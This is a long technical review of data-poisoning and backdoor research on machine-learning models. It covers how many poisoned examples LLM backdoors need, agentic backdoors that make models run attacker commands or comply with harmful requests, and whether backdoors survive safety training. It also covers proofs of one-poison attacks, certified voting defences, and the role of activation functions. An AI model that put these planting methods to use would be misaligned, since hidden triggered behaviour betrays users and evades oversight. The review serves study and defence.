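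They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate. The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

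Two later studies agree that the number of poisoned examples matters most, but they find different thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Above that threshold, the models complied with harmful requests about five times as often with the trigger as without it. GPT-3.5-turbo learned only to answer "Sure" and stop, without producing any harmful content.

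In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a 4-billion-weight model that can use software tools. They tested a backdoor that makes the model add a hidden action to its normal work in response to a trigger. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and did so commonly only with about 1,000 or more. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often performed the hidden action without the trigger.

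| Study | Training stage | Behavior after the trigger | Poisoned examples needed | Size of the datasets compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training | Gibberish | Between 100 and 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 50–90 | 1,000–100,000 examples |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning, Llama | Compliance with harmful requests | About 50 | 1,000–10,000 examples |
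| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 4-billion model | Hidden action | 750–1,000 | 795–3,181 clean examples |

The studies define success differently, so their thresholds are not strictly comparable. The thresholds range from about 50 to about 1,000, and none of these results suggests that 250 is a general requirement. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so their result is weaker evidence on dilution than the Llama and GPT-3.5 experiments, which varied it a hundredfold.

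### Model size

When an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents regardless of model size, larger models are easier targets in one respect, because their larger web crawls offer more places to plant those documents. The documents still have to survive the filtering that developers apply to crawled text (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026). Whether larger models also learn a backdoor more readily is a separate question.

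Bowen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning during fine-tuning. A smaller comparison in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) weakly supports this. The attack success rate was 85.7% for a model with 1.1 billion weights and 89.5% for one with 7 billion. However, the larger model was also much less accurate on clean inputs, at 84.2% against 98.7%. Because the comparison includes only two models, both differences could have causes other than size.

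Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a follow-up that shares some authors with the 250-document study. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker chose. One trigger was an ordinary string that could occur in a user's own request, and the other was a rare sequence of symbols.

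The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Allowing 32 attempts raises these rates. In a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one.

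All three models were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so a change in dosage cannot explain the increase. But the smallest model had far more training text per weight than the largest, and results for the same size varied widely between seeds, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-weight model with the ordinary trigger. The trend is clear over this range, but 4 billion weights is too small to establish what happens in the largest commercial models.

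The wording of the poisoned documents mattered as much as model size. Documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose led to the 92.7% success rate in the largest model, while sample conversations that showed the same behavior led to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response, but not something the model has learned as a fact. The number of poisoned documents is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what they contain.

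### Damage to general quality

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, generalizes too broadly from the 250-document study. It presents as a general finding that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The experiments that varied the amount of clean data tested backdoors, and attacks on a model's general quality behave differently.

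Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pre-training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Under this law, adding clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed reduces the damage. Random corruption probably differs from a backdoor in this way because it affects predictions that clean text also trains, so the clean text counteracts it.

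In a simple theory, the exponent a would be 2, because poisoning moves the weights away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that distance. Halving the poisoning rate would then cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Their explanation for real language models depends on an assumption about the shape of the loss, for which they have numerical evidence but no proof. The measurements alone show that the poisoned share of the training data still matters for this kind of attack.

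### Whether a backdoor survives later training

PC Gamer reported that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The same phrase appears in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an announcement by two of the study's authors, Davies and Gal (2025). The experiment only tested models of up to 13 billion weights, and its backdoor only produced gibberish, so it does not show that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any model. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also objects that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

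Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish attack only during and at the end of pre-training, before any post-training, so the experiment did not show that the backdoor was permanent. Their separate tests showed that clean training can weaken a backdoor. A backdoor that made Pythia switch to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pre-training. When they poisoned only the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after about 100,000 clean examples.

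They also simulated safety training with examples in which someone asks a question in German and the model answers in English. This reduced the German backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar reversal in a model with 1.7 billion weights, where a backdoor planted in supervised fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2%, but DPO on clean data deactivated it.

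Other backdoors have survived post-training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, and these persisted through safety training, especially in larger models. However, Zhang and colleagues note that this experiment used a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data, which may not realistically represent poisoned web pages. Their own gibberish backdoor survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. This is a little over twice the 420,000 tokens in the 250-document experiment, so a gibberish backdoor made with 250 documents might survive post-training too.

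One possible reason for the mixed results is that post-training often does not address the backdoor's behavior. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted to make a model comply with them did not survive. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, contains no examples that correct gibberish after a rare trigger. This does not explain every case, since Hubinger's backdoors survived safety training.

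Hu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor persisted through a longer sequence of post-training. In their largest model, trained on about half a million poisoned documents, the success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare trigger, they measured the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. This share was 20.0% with half a million poisoned documents, 0.8% with about 50,000, and 1.4% with 2,500, which is ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is probably noise, but both are far below 20.0%.

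## Proofs about how many poisoned examples are enough

Each threshold found in the experiments applies to one kind of model, one dataset and one attack, whereas a proof covers every training set that meets its assumptions. Some proofs guarantee that an attack will succeed with very few poisoned examples, in one case a single one, and others guarantee that even hundreds cannot change a given prediction. These results are compatible because they assume different training methods and different limits on the attacker.

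### Controlling a sum through one term

Ordinary training updates the weights using the average gradient, which is the sum of the examples' gradients divided by the number of examples. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker who controls one term of a sum and knows the others can set the total to any value. If the clean gradients add up to G and the attacker wants a total of T, the poisoned example has to contribute T − G. More clean data may make G larger, but the attacker can respond with a larger term as long as nothing limits its size.

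*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) turns this into an attack on linear regression, which predicts a number w·x and has the loss ½(w·x − y)², as in the toy model. The attacker chooses the final weights w and adds up the gradients of the clean examples at those weights. Suppose the attacker wants w = (2, 1), and the clean gradients there are (1, 0), (0.5, −1) and (1.5, −1). They add up to (3, −2), so the poisoned example needs the gradient (−3, 2) to bring the total to zero. The input x = (−3, 2) with the label −5 has this gradient, because the prediction is −4, the error is 1, and the gradient is the error times x. Since this loss has no other low points, training ends at the attacker's weights.

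Hoang claims the same for logistic regression, the standard linear model for classification, but that cannot be right in general. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a limit that contradicts it. An example that pushes the weights further in the direction they already point has to agree with the model, and the more strongly it agrees, the smaller its gradient g becomes. The product w·g therefore never falls below about −0.28, however extreme the example. To cancel an average clean gradient ḡ, the attacker needs at least

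w·ḡ / 0.28

poisoned examples for every clean one. Linear regression has no such floor, so a single example can be enough.

For neural networks, Lu and colleagues used a version of this formula to estimate how much poison it would take to reach a particular set of damaged weights. For one set that lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.7 percentage points, they estimated 1.29 poisoned images per clean image. At that ratio, their attack lowered accuracy by 20.0 points. With only 3% poison, the attack could not reproduce the weights but still lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 5.5 points for their attack from the previous year. An amount of poison below the threshold therefore cannot produce those exact weights, but it can still lower accuracy.

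### One poisoned example from an attacker who has not seen the data

Few attackers know every clean example. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, prove that one poisoned example can be enough without that knowledge. Their first version covered linear models, and the revised one, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, adds deeper networks. Earlier proofs required the attacker either to know all the data or to poison a substantial share of it. This attacker knows how the victim trains, the number of clean examples n, a limit R on their length, and a limit B on the size of the model's scores. (The length of an input is the square root of the sum of its squared values.)

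The attacker picks a random direction, places one example at a distance r along it, and labels it +1. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.018 in size, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. Let τ be an upper limit on the size of this cosine for all the clean examples. With 1,000 clean examples, the chance that all the cosines are below τ = 0.1 in size is over 99.99%.

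The victim trains a linear classifier, which answers +1 when w·x is positive, by minimizing

½‖w‖² + C × the sum over all examples of max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalizes every example whose score does not reach 1 on the correct side. C sets the balance between the two terms.

The proof shows that the poisoned example x_p must have a score of at least 1 after training. Suppose its score were below 1, and consider the gradient's component in the direction of x_p, multiplied by r. The poisoned example contributes −Cr². Each clean example contributes at most CτRr, because it is nearly perpendicular to x_p, so all of them together contribute at most CnτRr even if every one pulls against the poison. The first term of the loss contributes less than 1. The total is therefore below

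1 + CnτRr − Cr²

If this is negative, a small step towards x_p would lower the loss, so training cannot have finished. It is negative whenever

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

With n = 1,000, R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the product nτR is 100 and the bound is ½(100 + √10,004), or about 100.01. The poisoned example must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean one. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B × x_p to an input, so the trigger is very long too. The clean input's score is at least −B and the trigger raises it by at least B, so the new score is never negative.

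The single poisoned example must be much longer than any clean one. The length it needs grows in proportion to n, the number of clean examples, so with 50,000 clean examples it would be about 5,000. That is about a tenth of the clean examples' combined length, if each has the maximum length.

A victim can block an example like this by scaling every input down to a fixed length or rejecting long ones. Image formats already limit length. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the longest CIFAR-10 image, pure white, has a length of about 55, only twice that of a uniform mid-gray image. Under such a limit, the proof no longer guarantees that the attack will work, but it may still work. The proof allows for the worst case, in which all the clean examples pull against the poison. If their pulls had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and by a rough estimate a length of 1.3 would be enough in the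 example above.

The guarantee also requires much less poisoning if the attacker knows a direction that clean data never use, like the sticker input in the toy model. The bound then falls to 1/√C regardless of n. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned linear model then makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as a clean model. They checked this by adding an input that was zero in all the clean data, and the two models' predictions on 100 test examples agreed to two decimal places.

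In the general case, the guarantee for clean inputs is looser. With n = 1,000, the poisoned model's expected error on clean data, measured against the best possible predictor, is at most 1.001 times its error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. This bound is useful only if training works well on the mixture.

### The theorem in experiments and in ReLU networks

Peinemann and colleagues also tested the attack at lower strengths on seven datasets, including images, website data and word counts from spam. They trained linear models and ReLU networks with three or five hidden layers. In the classification tests, one poisoned example was enough to make the model give the attacker's answer for every triggered test input, with at most a modest loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The CIFAR-10 test was easier than the usual ten-class task because the network only had to tell vehicles from animals.

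On CIFAR-10, the spam data and a set of voice measurements, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one. The trigger also stayed within that length on the spam data, but on CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long. The researchers left evading detection to future work. An example of normal length can still look odd; a random direction in image space, for instance, looks like static.

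The proof for ReLU networks needs more assumptions. The layers must be very wide, the neurons must have no bias terms, and the weights must stay close to their random starting values during training. Under these conditions, the lengths of inputs and the angles between them change predictably from layer to layer, so the proof can bound how strongly clean examples interfere with the poisoned one. They interfere more than in a linear model, because a wide random ReLU layer maps even two perpendicular inputs to outputs with a cosine of about 0.32. The required length depends on many quantities and has no simple formula like the one for linear models. The final step, from the learned example to a trigger that works on any input, uses the way ReLU's output scales with its input.

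Real networks often move far from their starting weights as they learn useful features. The theorem is therefore strong evidence about linear models and very wide networks, but it does not settle the paper's broader opening hypothesis that one example can backdoor any machine-learning model.

### Robust aggregation and the number of weights

A defender can replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far any single gradient can move the result. The median is a simple example: the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 is 251.5, while the median is 2.5. The equivalent for gradients is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A defender can also use the clipped mean, which shortens every gradient above a chosen length before averaging. Later experiments test such clipping as a defence. As long as honest examples outnumber poisoned ones, these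 rules prevent the attacker from setting the combined gradient to any value they choose.

Hoang proves that an attacker may still be able to choose the final model. The theorem covers linear and logistic regression with H honest examples, P poisoned ones and D weights, under either the geometric median or the clipped mean. Its main condition is

D ≥ 169H²/P², or equivalently P/H ≥ 13/√D

When training uses the geometric median of the gradients, fewer poisoned examples are enough if the model has more weights. Each honest gradient pulls the median towards itself with the same force, regardless of the gradient's length. In many dimensions, these pulls are nearly perpendicular to one another and mostly cancel. With H honest examples and D weights, they add up to a force of at most 13H/√D at the attacker's chosen weights. The attacker adds P examples whose gradients are zero at those weights,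 which hold the median at zero against any force up to P. In linear regression, the attacker can make such examples by drawing inputs that look honest and labelling each with the chosen model's prediction. If P is at least 13H/√D, training stops at the chosen weights if it reaches them.

For one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, the condition gives 169 × 100² = 1.69 million weights. The theorem does not show that 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones could control a model of this size, because it also requires H ≥ 6,272 × D × ln D. For 1.69 million weights, that is about 152 billion honest examples, and therefore 1.5 billion poisoned ones at the same ratio. Hoang gives a variant for smaller datasets, but it requires P to be at least 728√(H ln D), which is about 276,000 poisoned examples for 10,000 honest ones.

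The remaining assumptions are also demanding. Honest inputs must have no preferred direction, which is not true of photographs, and the attacker must control both the inputs and the labels. The result guarantees that training would stay at the attacker's weights if it reached them, but not that it would reach them. The proof also uses the claim about logistic regression that Lu and colleagues contradict, so the result is better supported for linear regression.

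Hoang suggests limiting models to billions of weights in highly adversarial settings, but offers only informal arguments for neural networks. In a simulation with 5,000 honest examples and 5,000 weights, two attackers badly damaged linear regression even though the training rule discarded the most extreme gradient values for each weight. However, the simulated attackers sent false gradients directly, which Bouaziz and colleagues found more effective than supplying poisoned images.

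### Voting among separately trained models

Robust aggregation still trains one model on all the data, so every poisoned example can affect every weight. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) instead train many models and use each example to train only one of them. Their method, DPA, is a certified defence, meaning it comes with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given prediction.

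DPA divides the training set into k parts. For images, it adds up the pixel values and uses the remainder after division by k to pick the part. It then trains one model on each part and predicts the class with the most votes. An image's part must depend on that image alone, because if the program assigned images in turn, one extra image near the start would move all the later ones to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds. An inserted or deleted image can then change only one model and one vote.

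Suppose 50 models classify a CIFAR-10 image, with 30 votes for frog, 12 for bird and 8 spread over other classes. An attacker does the most damage by turning frog votes into bird votes, since each change narrows the lead by two. Frog still wins 22 to 20 after eight changes, but a ninth ties the vote at 21, and DPA breaks ties in favor of the class listed first, which is bird. The certificate for this image is eight insertions or deletions. Altering an image counts as two, because it removes the old version from one part and may put the new one in another, so the certificate covers four altered images.

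The model's owner can calculate this certificate without knowing which examples are poisoned. It guarantees that if the training set contains at most eight inserted examples, a model trained the same way without them would have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

The table shows how many changes DPA can withstand for at least half of the test images. The last column is for a variant in which the attacker can change only labels, so every model can learn from all the images but uses the labels from only one part of the data.

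| Dataset | Insertions or deletions | Label changes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

For insertions, the figure is about 0.8% of the training set on MNIST but only 0.018% on CIFAR-10. Splitting the training set into more parts means the attacker has more votes to overturn, but each model has fewer examples to learn from. A few dozen images are enough to train a fairly good digit classifier, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier needs far more.

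This also lowers accuracy. Lu and colleagues trained on 70% of the standard MNIST training set, so each model had about 35 images when there were 1,200 models and 14 when there were 3,000. They measured the following accuracies on clean data, in percent.

| Type of model | One model | 1,200 models | 3,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35 | 91.33 | 89.97 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04 | 94.65 | 92.37 |
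| Convolutional network | 99.13 | 95.53 | 93.15 |

To lower overall accuracy, they then added poisoned images equal to 0.8% of the training set. The undefended three-layer network fell by 2.25 points to 95.79%. The defended system, a vote of 1,200 such networks, fell by only 1.29 points but was still less accurate, at 93.36%. With logistic regression, the defended system was more accurate than the undefended one, at 86.65% against 84.10%. An owner who mainly fears a targeted attack might accept lower average accuracy, because that measure barely reflects the damage from such an attack.

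### Other certificates and the lethal dose conjecture

Earlier certified defences gave weaker or different guarantees. Levine and Feizi report that a method by Rosenfeld and colleagues certified fewer than 200 label changes on MNIST for at least half of the test images, with less than 60% clean accuracy. Weber and colleagues added random noise to the training images, but on a two-class version of MNIST their largest certificate allowed a total change equivalent to two pixels across all 13,007 images. Steinhardt and colleagues limited the loss of overall accuracy but did not guarantee any particular prediction.

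*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists several methods related to DPA. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, so its certificates hold only with some probability. Hash Bagging is designed to protect many predictions at once, because an attacker can use the same poisoned examples against all of them.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller parts and uses each one to train several models. A poisoned example then affects more models, but there are also more votes in total. The method's advantage over DPA is that each example affects a fixed group of models, some of which may already have voted for another class. The attacker gains less from changing those models than from flipping a vote for the winning class, which the worst-placed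 poisoned example always does under DPA.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/m poisoned ones. DPA comes close to this limit by giving each model the m examples it needs. With 60,000 images and m = 50, there are 1,200 models, and an attacker has to change at most 600 votes to defeat even a unanimous prediction. If the conjecture is true, and DPA and Finite Aggregation use the most efficient learner, no defence can beat them by more than a constant factor. The best way to certify robustness against more poisoned examples would then be to find models that learn from fewer clean ones.

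### Why the two kinds of theorem are compatible

The one-poison theorem concerns a single model trained on all the data. Under DPA, the same poisoned example would go into only one part of the data, so it could take over only the model trained on that part. It could change only one vote, however long it was compared with a clean example.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that these defences stop backdoors only if the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data, and the long trigger might. In the example with 3,072 dimensions, a trigger 100 times as long as a clean input would typically change an unpoisoned linear model's score by 1.8 times the length of the model's weight vector, while a clean input's score can be at most that length. The trigger could therefore change the clean models' predictions too, and the certificate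 would still be valid because the poisoned example had not caused the error.

Hoang's theorem doesn't conflict with DPA's guarantee either, because the theorem requires a share of the data to be poisoned, while the guarantee covers up to a certain number of poisoned examples. At one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, a training set with 60,000 honest images would contain 600 poisoned ones. With 1,200 models, those 600 could change half the votes, the point at which even a unanimous prediction loses its certificate.

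The certificates also do not rule out most of the attacks in the experiments. Half of the CIFAR-10 test images are certified against nine insertions or deletions, but Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned images when they trained all layers, and *MetaPoison* used 500. Certifying a prediction against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues inserted would require a lead of at least 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 separately trained language models.

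## The mathematical argument that unbounded activations amplify poison

None of the theorems above compares one activation function with another. Wang and colleagues say in their 2023 paper on overfitting that ReLU aids backdoors, but they do not derive this from the equations of training. An argument for it can start from training, where a neuron with a very large output might give a poisoned example more influence over the weights, or from the finished network, where a small trigger has to cause a large change in the logits. The appendix to their paper starts from the finished network, but the training argument is simpler and needs only one neuron.

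### The gradient of a single neuron

Consider a network with one input, one neuron and one output, f(x) = aφ(wx). Here φ is the activation function, w is the weight on the input, and a is the weight on the neuron's output. With the loss ½(f − y)², the gradients are

for a: (f − y) · φ(wx)

for w: (f − y) · a · φ′(wx) · x

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. Suppose a = 0.1, w = 1 and the label y is 0.

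With ReLU and an input of 1, the neuron outputs 1, the network outputs 0.1, and the gradient for a is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. With an input of 100, the neuron outputs 100, the network outputs 10, and the gradient for a is 10 × 100 = 1,000. This gradient is 10,000 times larger because the neuron's output and the error each grew by a factor of 100. The gradient for w also grows 10,000-fold, from 0.01 to 100.

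With tanh, the neuron outputs 0.76 for an input of 1 and almost exactly 1 for an input of 100. The gradient for a therefore rises only from 0.058 to 0.1, about 1.7-fold. The gradient for w falls from 0.003 to almost zero, because tanh is flat at 100.

This is the best case for the claim about ReLU. One example with an input of 100 contributes about 100 times as much to the gradient for a as 99 examples with an input of 1 combined. With tanh, it contributes less than 2% as much as those 99 examples.

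However, a huge gradient does not give the attacker precise control. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single ReLU step on the large example moves a to −99.9 and w to −9. The neuron then outputs zero for every positive input, and both gradients vanish. An attacker could use this to damage the network, but it does not create a backdoor.

### Cross-entropy loss and the range of pixels

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The error term in the gradient is then a predicted probability minus a label of 0 or 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1. If a sigmoid σ turns the single output f, a logit, into a probability, the gradient for a is (σ(f) − y) · φ(wx). When the input to the ReLU network rises from 1 to 100, the error term rises only from 0.525 to almost 1, so the gradient grows 190-fold instead of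 10,000-fold.

The gradient also depends on the label. If the label is 1 instead of 0, the ReLU network already assigns the correct answer a probability of 99.995% for the large input. The gradient for a then has a magnitude of 0.005, compared with 0.475 for an input of 1. A large activation therefore increases an example's gradient only while the network misclassifies that example.

An input of 100 is also unrealistic for images, since even a pure white image has only twice the vector length of a mid-gray one. The table shows how many times larger the gradient for *a* becomes when the input rises from 1 to 100 or from 1 to 2, again with a label of 0.

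| New input | Loss | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Squared error | 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 100 | Cross-entropy | 190 | 1.3 |
| 2 | Squared error | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Cross-entropy | 2.1 | 1.3 |

For a doubled input and cross-entropy loss, the difference between the two activation functions is less than a factor of two.

Signals in deeper layers can be larger than the pixel values, because each layer's weights multiply the signal from the previous layer. Three ReLU layers that each enlarge a signal fivefold enlarge it 125-fold, whereas tanh layers would keep each output between −1 and 1. The limit on pixel values therefore weakens the argument but does not refute it. To exploit this amplification, an attacker has to find an image whose signal the network's weights enlarge, which is difficult without knowing the weights.

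### Bounded influence

A bounded activation function might provide what statisticians call bounded influence. The influence function measures how fast an estimate begins to change when an observation is given a little weight. An observation's influence on the mean grows without limit as it moves further from the mean, whereas its influence on the median is bounded.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, apply the same idea to poisoned examples. They multiply the poisoned examples' loss by a number β and raise β from 0 to 1, so that the model gradually takes the poison into account. At the start, the trained weights move at the rate

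−H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the poisoned examples' loss and H is the curvature of the training loss, a matrix that records how strongly the loss resists a change in each direction.

In linear regression, g is the error times the input, and both can grow without limit. Cross-entropy loss limits the error, and tanh, a bounded activation function, limits the signal that reaches the next layer. Together they limit the gradient for the weights above the neuron, such as a, and therefore a poisoned example's effect on those weights.

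Bounding the activation does not bound the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights, because that gradient contains the raw input as a factor. In the one-input example, w was protected because tanh is flat for large weighted sums, but with more inputs an attacker can avoid the flat part. Suppose a tanh neuron has the weights (1, 0), its output weight is 0.1, and the poisoned input is (0, 100) with the label 1. The weighted sum is zero, where tanh is steepest. With squared error, the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights is (0, −10), and one step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes them to (1, 1). The neuron now responds to the second input as strongly as to the first. Random directions in image space come close to this case, since they are nearly perpendicular to most weight vectors.

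A limit on g does not limit H⁻¹ either. The loss has little curvature along a direction that clean examples hardly use, such as the sticker input in the toy model. A gradient of 1 where the curvature is 0.01 has the same influence as a gradient of 100 where the curvature is 1. A trigger can therefore have a large influence without any large activation.

In one example, Cinà and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on two-dimensional data. It used a radial basis function, which measures how close an input is to each training example and never exceeds 1. This bound did not prevent the backdoor. With strong regularization (a penalty on large weights), the classifier fitted the backdoor only when β was high, but with a weaker penalty it did so even when β was low.

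### Normalization and adaptive optimizers

The one-neuron model also leaves out parts of the networks in the backdoor literature, such as batch normalization, which Wang and colleagues include in their description of a layer. This step subtracts the mean of a neuron's outputs across a batch and divides by their standard deviation. If one example in a batch of B produces a huge output and the others produce zero, the huge output is normalized to √(B − 1) regardless of its original size, which is about 11 for a batch of 128. In convolutional layers the mean is also taken over positions in the image, so a small patch can reach a higher value, but there is still a limit.

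Batch normalization restrains large signals during training but not necessarily afterwards. A trained network normalizes with averages stored from training, so if a triggered image produces ten times the usual signal, that signal is still unusually large after normalization.

The optimizer also matters. Wang and colleagues trained all the *MM-BD* classifiers on their four main datasets with Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Multiplying every gradient by 100 therefore leaves its steps almost unchanged.

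A single extreme gradient does not help the attacker much either. Suppose a weight has had gradients near zero for a long time and then receives one gradient of size G. With Adam's standard settings, the first average becomes 0.1G and the second 0.001G², so the step is

learning rate × 0.1G / √(0.001G²) ≈ 3.2 × learning rate

G cancels, so it does not affect the size of this step. The running average keeps the weight moving for a while, to a total of about 32 times the learning rate if no other gradients arrive, but this total does not depend on G either. A lone gradient of 1,000 therefore moves the weight no further than a lone gradient of 1. The 10,000-fold difference in the one-neuron calculation arises under plain gradient descent, not under Adam. This agrees with Bouaziz and colleagues' finding that poisoned images did much less damage under Adam.

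### Larger signals can teach a weaker backdoor

Even under plain gradient descent, the gradient at the start of training is a poor guide to the result. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied an attacker who can choose the strength α of the trigger in the training data, but whose trigger at the time of use has a fixed strength, like a sticker of a certain size. For regularized linear models with squared loss, they prove that the learned weight on a typical trigger is approximately proportional to

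α / (B + Cα²)

where B and C do not depend on α. The weight rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero.

The simplest case has one poisoned example with label 1, a trigger of strength α, and one weight u on the trigger. The loss is ½(αu − 1)² + ½u², and the best weight is α/(1 + α²), which is 0.099 for α = 0.1, 0.5 for α = 1, and 0.099 for α = 10. The gradient at u = 0 has size α, so the strongest trigger starts with a gradient 100 times that of the weakest, but both end with the same weight. A small weight is enough to produce the right output when the trigger is strong, but that weight has little effect on the output when the trigger appears at normal strength.

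Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. Averaged over 25 runs, the attack success rate peaked at a moderate trigger strength in training and then fell, while clean accuracy rose. The theory covers only linear models, so the explanation for the deep network is less certain. The result also depends on the trigger staying fixed when the model is used. If the attacker could apply the stronger trigger then too, its effect in the simple version would be αu = α²/(1 + α²), which rises towards 1 as α grows. The one-poison theorem relies on the attacker having this kind of freedom.

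### The change in logits that a backdoor requires

In the finished network, let m(x) be the logit of the target class t minus the logit of the true class s. Suppose the network classifies a clean image x from class s with a margin above τ, and the same image with the trigger δ as class t, also with a margin above τ. Then

m(x) < −τ and m(x + δ) > τ

Subtracting gives m(x + δ) − m(x) > 2τ. This step is exact. If the network is roughly linear between the two images, the change is approximately δ·∇m(x), where ∇m(x) is the gradient of m with respect to the pixels. This gives the inequality of Wang and colleagues:

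δ·∇m(x) > 2τ

The product cannot exceed the length of δ times the length of the gradient, so the gradient must be longer than 2τ/‖δ‖. For τ = 5 and a trigger of length 0.5, the gradient must be longer than 10/0.5 = 20.

That length is realistic. In *MM-BD*, one trigger raises every second pixel by 3/255 in a chessboard pattern, and another raises a single pixel by 75/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, their lengths are about 0.46 and 0.51, less than 2% of the length of a mid-gray image.

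The appendix appears to contain two errors, neither of which affects the inequality. One formula adds the logit of the source class instead of subtracting it, and a later comparison of gradients names the source class instead of the target class.

The linear approximation is a bigger problem, because it can fail for exactly the kind of backdoor that concerns researchers. Let v run from 0 (no trigger) to 1 (full trigger), and suppose

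m = −6 + 24 · max(0, v − ½)

The difference m goes from −6 to 6, so both margins exceed 5. But at the clean image the ReLU neuron is off and the gradient is zero. Strictly, only the *average* slope between the two images must exceed 2τ, which requires a steep stretch somewhere between them. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their backdoored networks that respond only to the trigger, and such neurons can behave this way.

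### Why the inequality does not single out ReLU

The derivation never mentions the activation function. Any network that has learned the backdoor with these margins satisfies the exact version, including a tanh network. For example, one tanh neuron with an output weight of 6 gives

m = 6 · tanh(10v − 5)

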